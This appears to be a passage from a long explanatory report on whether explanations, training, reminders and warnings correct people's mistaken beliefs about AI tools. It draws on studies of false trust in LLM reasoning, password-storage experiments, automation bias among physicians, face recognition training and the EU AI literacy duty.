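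In one problem, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader would naturally pick the earlier sentence that gave the distance, but the one that influenced it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Removing that sentence made the model start a different sentence, which may not have changed the final answer. The test therefore shows that people can't easily trace how a text developed, but not that they would be wrong about the main reason for the model's conclusion.

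### Explanations that help people judge an answer

Explanations may help people spot errors even if they describe the model incompletely. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), a language model's explanations improved 20 volunteers' accuracy on questions about trust by about 29%. But if most of the model's answers were right, the explanations could have raised accuracy just by persuading people to agree with those answers.

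Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) avoided this problem in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* by making half of the answers wrong. They recruited high-school graduates and assigned 25 to each of five groups. Each person judged a model's answers to eight difficult science and maths problems and received a bonus for each correct judgment.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
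|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, seeing the full reasoning made people accept more right answers but no more wrong ones. For full reasoning, then, the figures don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. Showing arguments for and against the answer was the most promising approach, because people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

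People judged the AI's answers less accurately when they found its full reasoning helpful for understanding how it reached them. They accepted 87% of the answers in those cases, but only 56% of their judgments were correct, compared with 67% when they found the reasoning unhelpful. A developer who asks users whether they like an explanation could therefore keep one that makes them less careful.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) suggests that written reasoning is often more useful for rejecting an answer than for confirming one. An impossible step is a good reason to doubt the answer, but a sensible argument may leave out what actually led the model to it. A developer can test a stated reason by changing the input. If a model rejects an insurance claim and gives a missing receipt as the only reason, the developer can add a receipt and rerun the claim.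 If the model still rejects it, the explanation was at best incomplete.

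## Whether training, reminders and warnings correct mistaken beliefs

Practitioners must interpret the information from explanation tools themselves. A course can teach them directly what a component's output means, and a reminder or warning can alert them to a problem while they work.

Training, reminders and warnings may change what people say, what they build, or both. For example, an integrator may test the threshold on Mr Novak's door because her manager told her to, while still believing that a score of 0.93 means a 93% chance of a match.

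### An assignment with a trap in the data

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) provides the fullest evidence on what engineers build. In this randomised experiment, the researchers asked roughly 400 machine learning engineers to write a program that predicts people's maths scores from job application details. Each engineer then applied their program to 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew.

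About 80% of the engineers were attending a machine learning bootcamp at a university, where the task was a graded assignment. More than half of this group had already graduated, and they averaged 1.2 years of work experience. The researchers also hired 60 freelancers, who averaged 3.9 years.

Most of the engineers received a training sample that over-represented people who fit the stereotype about who is good at maths. Such a sample can bias a program's predictions. Suppose that half of all women are graduates, who average 300 points, and the other half average 220, so the true average is 260. A sample with 10 graduates and 90 non-graduates has an average of 228, so a program trained on it to predict scores from sex alone would underestimate women by 32 points on average. An engineer who knows the true proportions can correct this by giving each graduate nine times as much weight as each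 non-graduate.

| Group | Training data | Help given | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Biased | None | Baseline |
| Better data | Representative | None | Less bias, and engineers worked longer |
| Reminder | Biased | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, but mainly because they were less scattered |
| Reminder and guidance | Biased | The reminder and a jargon-free paper on correcting unrepresentative samples | Less bias among engineers who understood the guidance, but most did not follow it |

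The reminder's effect is easy to misread because a program can become more accurate without becoming much fairer. Suppose two women would each score 260. One program predicts 200 and 280, and another predicts 240 for both. The average error is 40 points for the first program and 20 for the second, but both underestimate the women's scores by 20 points on average.

Cowgill and colleagues' summary of the results does not give the exact share of engineers who understood the guidance. Those who did not understand it wrote worse programs than engineers who had received only the reminder. The success of those who did understand it is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because the researchers could randomly assign who received the guidance but not who understood it. The engineers who understood it may have been better programmers to begin with.

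Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) registered the plan for the experiment under the same title. They anticipated that programmers might misunderstand the guidance, ignore it or apply it incorrectly. The finished programs can't show how often each happened.

Better data reduced bias the most, and about a third of its benefit came from extra effort. The researchers also randomly assigned students one of two pass marks and one of two amounts of extra credit for the same improvement in accuracy. Engineers with representative data responded more strongly to these incentives, perhaps because an extra hour of work improved their programs more.

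Engineers who were women, belonged to a minority or scored low on a test of implicit bias did not write less biased programs. But two men's programs tended to make the same errors, so averaging the predictions of a man's program and a woman's improved accuracy. A company could reduce some errors this way without correcting anyone's beliefs.

The experiment covered one assignment, so it can't show whether engineers remembered the reminder on their next project. The engineers also trained their own models, whereas an integrator who rents a vendor's component usually can't reweight its training data.

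### One sentence in the instructions

Reminders have had larger effects on a simpler task, storing passwords. A careful developer stores a hash, a hard-to-reverse string computed from the password, so that someone who steals the database can't read the passwords directly.

Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020), in *Replication*, gave freelance developers a password-storage task before AI coding assistants became common. Only 5 of the 21 developers whose instructions did not mention security submitted a secure solution, compared with 15 of the 22 who were told to store the passwords securely.

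In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 80 freelancers, who averaged nine years of software development experience. They randomly assigned 20 to each of four groups. One group received the instruction "Please ensure that the user password is stored securely", another was told to use an AI tool, a third received both instructions and the fourth received neither. The researchers scored each solution from 0 to 7 and asked anyone who had stored passwords as plain text to revise their work.

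| Instruction | First solutions in plain text | Average first score | Average final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Use an AI tool | 17 of 20 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Store passwords securely | 3 of 20 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Both | 6 of 20 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

Asking developers for security after their first attempt also worked well. The group with no initial instruction ended with the highest average, though the groups were small. Most of the developers could evidently produce a better solution but had not treated security as part of the job.

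The developers' own accounts would not have revealed the effect of telling them to store passwords securely. Of the 40 who were told, 31 said they would have done so anyway. But of the 40 who weren't told, only eight submitted anything other than plain text at first.

Developers who wrote safer code did not necessarily understand it. In the survey after the task, half of the 80 developers described hashing as encryption or used the two words interchangeably. Encryption is meant to be reversible by anyone with the key, while a password hash is meant to be irreversible. Some of the developers may just have been using the words loosely. Yardim and colleagues also did not test these beliefs before the task, so they can't say whether the task changed what the developers believed.

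A false belief clearly did keep a few developers from acting on a request for security. The researchers asked 41 developers to revise their work, and six declined. Three of those six were confident that they had "encrypted" the passwords, but they had used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse.

Among developers who received both instructions, those who reported using an AI assistant scored significantly higher than those who did not. But the developers chose whether to use one, and the non-users may have paid less attention to instructions in general.

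The freelancers knew they were taking part in a study, and nobody checked how they stored passwords in later jobs. In a companion study by the same researchers, 11 of 21 computer science students said it was important to check an AI assistant's answers, but only two of the 21 checked every piece of code before using it.

### Warnings that developers overrode

A warning is harder to make effective than a reminder when a plausible answer is already on the screen. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, gave 76 freelance developers a similar password task. In three of the four conditions, developers had a ChatGPT-like assistant that the researchers had rigged to suggest MD5, an old hashing method.

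MD5 is unsafe for passwords because computers can calculate it quickly. There are about 209 billion possible passwords of eight lowercase letters. An attacker who tested 10 billion a second would try them all in 21 seconds. With a deliberately slow method that allowed only 10,000 tests a second, the same search would take about eight months.

In one study, prompts about security, warnings about insecure AI suggestions, and official guidelines on storing passwords all improved developers' awareness of security. But 32% of the developers who were warned about insecure suggestions accepted weak code because they mistakenly thought it was secure, and many of them were confident in their choice.

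The warnings failed 32% of the time, but how much they helped depends on how many developers would have accepted the code without a warning. If 80% would have accepted it, the warnings protected 48% of developers. If 40% would have, the warnings protected only 8%.

The developers who accepted the code may have read the warning as a general caution that did not apply to that particular suggestion. Developers can't learn from the word "insecure" what is wrong with MD5, and the word seems wrong when the code runs correctly. In the 2024 experiment with 119 practitioners, ready-made charts similarly led people to accept tempting wrong answers. Developers also still decide what to do after a warning, as they do with most automatic checkers for misused cloud services.

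### Students who trained a small language model

A lesson can explain how a component works instead of only warning about its output. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (Pope and Tedre, 2026), first-year students at a Finnish university trained language models in their web browsers. The students chose a text, such as a collection of children's stories or Shakespeare's works, and watched the model's output change from random letters to increasingly coherent sentences within minutes.

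Before and after the homework, 162 students explained how and why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text. The course had not yet covered machine learning. Mentions of misconceptions, such as the idea that the model had translated badly from English to Finnish, fell from 37 to 10. The share of students who blamed the training data rose from 13% to 38%.

The sequence took one week and had no control group, so the study can't separate the effect of training a model from the effect of answering the same question twice. The tool also showed whether the chosen text was large enough for the model. Students could have taken the answer "the training data is too small" from the screen, although it may not explain a particular mistake by a large commercial model.

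Pope and Tedre also counted the belief that a model had failed to search the web as a misconception. It is one when the model only generates text, but many current products do search the web. A student who dropped the idea completely would misunderstand those products, just as an engineer's old belief can become false after an update.

*Thinking Before Prompting* (Nizamani, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2026) followed students for longer. The researchers taught the risks of language models over several weeks of a US computer science course, and asked students about their security concerns at the start and end of the semester. The answers of 244 students became more specific, and the students mentioned data leaks more often and prompt injection for the first time. Students also began to list hallucination as a security concern, which Zhang and colleagues considered a mistake when agent developers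 did it. This study had no control group either, and it did not measure whether students used the models more safely.

Results from students are weak evidence about engineers. Many students are forming their first explanation of how a model works, while an engineer may have an old one that has seemed to work for years. Students also know which material their teachers have just covered. They lose nothing by giving a better answer in writing, but an engineer who accepts that a threshold needs testing may have to delay a launch. And many engineers already know that training data matters, so the same lesson might teach them little.

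### Physicians who had taken an AI course

Trials with physicians come closer to showing how trained professionals behave. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a randomised trial of whether physicians trained in AI can resist a model's bad advice when they are free not to use the model. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it.

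NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour programme in AI literacy. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly gave some physicians error-free suggestions and others suggestions with serious errors. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the errors did significantly worse.

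So 20 hours of training did not make these physicians immune to bad advice. But the trial can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. Suppose the errors lowered their scores by 10 points. Without an untrained group for comparison, we can't tell whether the course halved what would have been a 20-point drop or made no difference.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial with the same limitation. The trial randomised access to a language model among 60 licensed physicians, but all of them had been trained in AI, so it could not measure the effect of training. To measure that, researchers would have to randomise the course, then give trained and untrained physicians a mixture of good and bad advice.

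Medical experience may offer more protection than a short course, but it doesn't offer enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

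| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups of readers did about equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that tested its staff only on correct suggestions would miss the difference between the groups. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced readers resisted them best, but more than half of their ratings were still wrong.

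*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found less automation bias among radiology residents at a higher level of training, with an odds ratio of 0.09. If junior residents showed the bias half the time, that ratio would mean senior residents showed it about 8% of the time. But the study had only 20 residents, who read written cases instead of images. Both studies compared levels of medical experience, which a 20-hour course on AI can't provide.

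### Face recognition without training

Training can't correct the mistaken beliefs of people who never receive it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, examined seven federal law enforcement agencies in *Facial Recognition Services* (2023). All seven had started using outside face recognition services without requiring training. Usable records from six of them showed about 60,000 searches made while no training requirement was in place.

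At the FBI, 196 staff had access to one service, but only 10 (5%) had completed face recognition training. FBI officials had told colleagues responsible for ethics and privacy that certain staff had to take the training, but the bureau only recommended it. Those colleagues could therefore have approved the service mistakenly believing that its users were trained.

According to FEDweek, the missing training covered how the technology works, which photographs suit it and how to interpret results. Similar training might have helped the Jacksonville Beach officer who wrote down a "93% match", although GAO's review did not cover his local force.

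The agencies have since changed their rules. In December 2023, the FBI made training compulsory for staff who use these services. Since June 2024, Homeland Security Investigations has had a process to ensure that only trained staff get accounts with Clearview AI, a face search company. US Customs and Border Protection stopped using its two services and created an online course for staff who plan to use face recognition.

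GAO accepted these changes as fulfilling its recommendations on training. This shows that the requirements exist, but not that anyone has measured whether staff now interpret results correctly. The customs course, for example, covers how to examine and compare facial features, which could help someone reject a poor candidate. Understanding search results is a different skill, and a well-trained examiner may still forget how many lookalikes a gallery of millions can contain.

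An agency could test such a course by randomly assigning staff to take it now or later and giving both groups the same searches. Only some of the galleries should contain the right person. The agency would count how often each group named an innocent person, then repeat the test after six months to see whether any benefit lasted.

### The EU's AI literacy duty

The EU's AI Act originally required organisations that supply AI systems (providers) or use them in their work (deployers) to ensure that their staff were AI literate. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) weakened this duty. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate or use AI systems on their behalf.

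The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. According to its preamble, a strict duty would not suit every organisation and placed an extra burden on smaller companies. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the new version an "obligation of means", which requires effort but not a particular result. KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) points out that employers do not have to guarantee that each person reaches a set level of competence.

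The duty still covers many people. According to 9am, a website for freelancers, even someone with no employees counts as a deployer when using an AI assistant to draft a client proposal. The Act describes AI literacy as the knowledge and skills to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks.

Under the amendment, a course would count as a measure that supports literacy, but the company that installed Mr Novak's lock would not have to show that the integrator could interpret a score of 0.93 afterwards. The amendment also calls for the European Artificial Intelligence Board to recommend common objectives. These could include testing what staff have learned, but a recommendation would not restore the old duty.

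### Comparing the effects

Only a few of these studies report figures that allow even a rough comparison:

| Intervention | Outcome | Without or before | With or after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking freelancers for secure storage, Danilova and colleagues | Submitted a secure solution | 24% | 68% | 44 points |
| The same request, Yardim and colleagues | Did not store passwords as plain text at first | 20% | 78% | 58 points |
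| Training a small language model, Pope and Tedre | Blamed wrong answers on training data | 13% | 38% | 25 points |

The first two results are similar, but the second outcome is easier to achieve because anything other than plain text counts, including weak methods such as MD5. The third result concerns what students wrote, not what they built, and some of the 25 points may come from repeating the question. The table therefore can't show that a request for security works twice as well as a lesson.

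The experiment by Cowgill and colleagues is not in the table because its summary gives the direction of each effect but not its size. It suggests that the large effects of the password reminders may not extend to every kind of problem. Secure password storage has well-known solutions that a developer can look up and copy, so a one-sentence reminder may be enough. To correct a biased sample, an engineer has to work out who is missing from it, and a reminder that the data may be biased doesn't provide that information.

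A reminder to test a face matcher's threshold would fall somewhere between the two. The instruction is simple and the method is well known, but the integrator would still need time to collect labelled photographs from the doorway camera.
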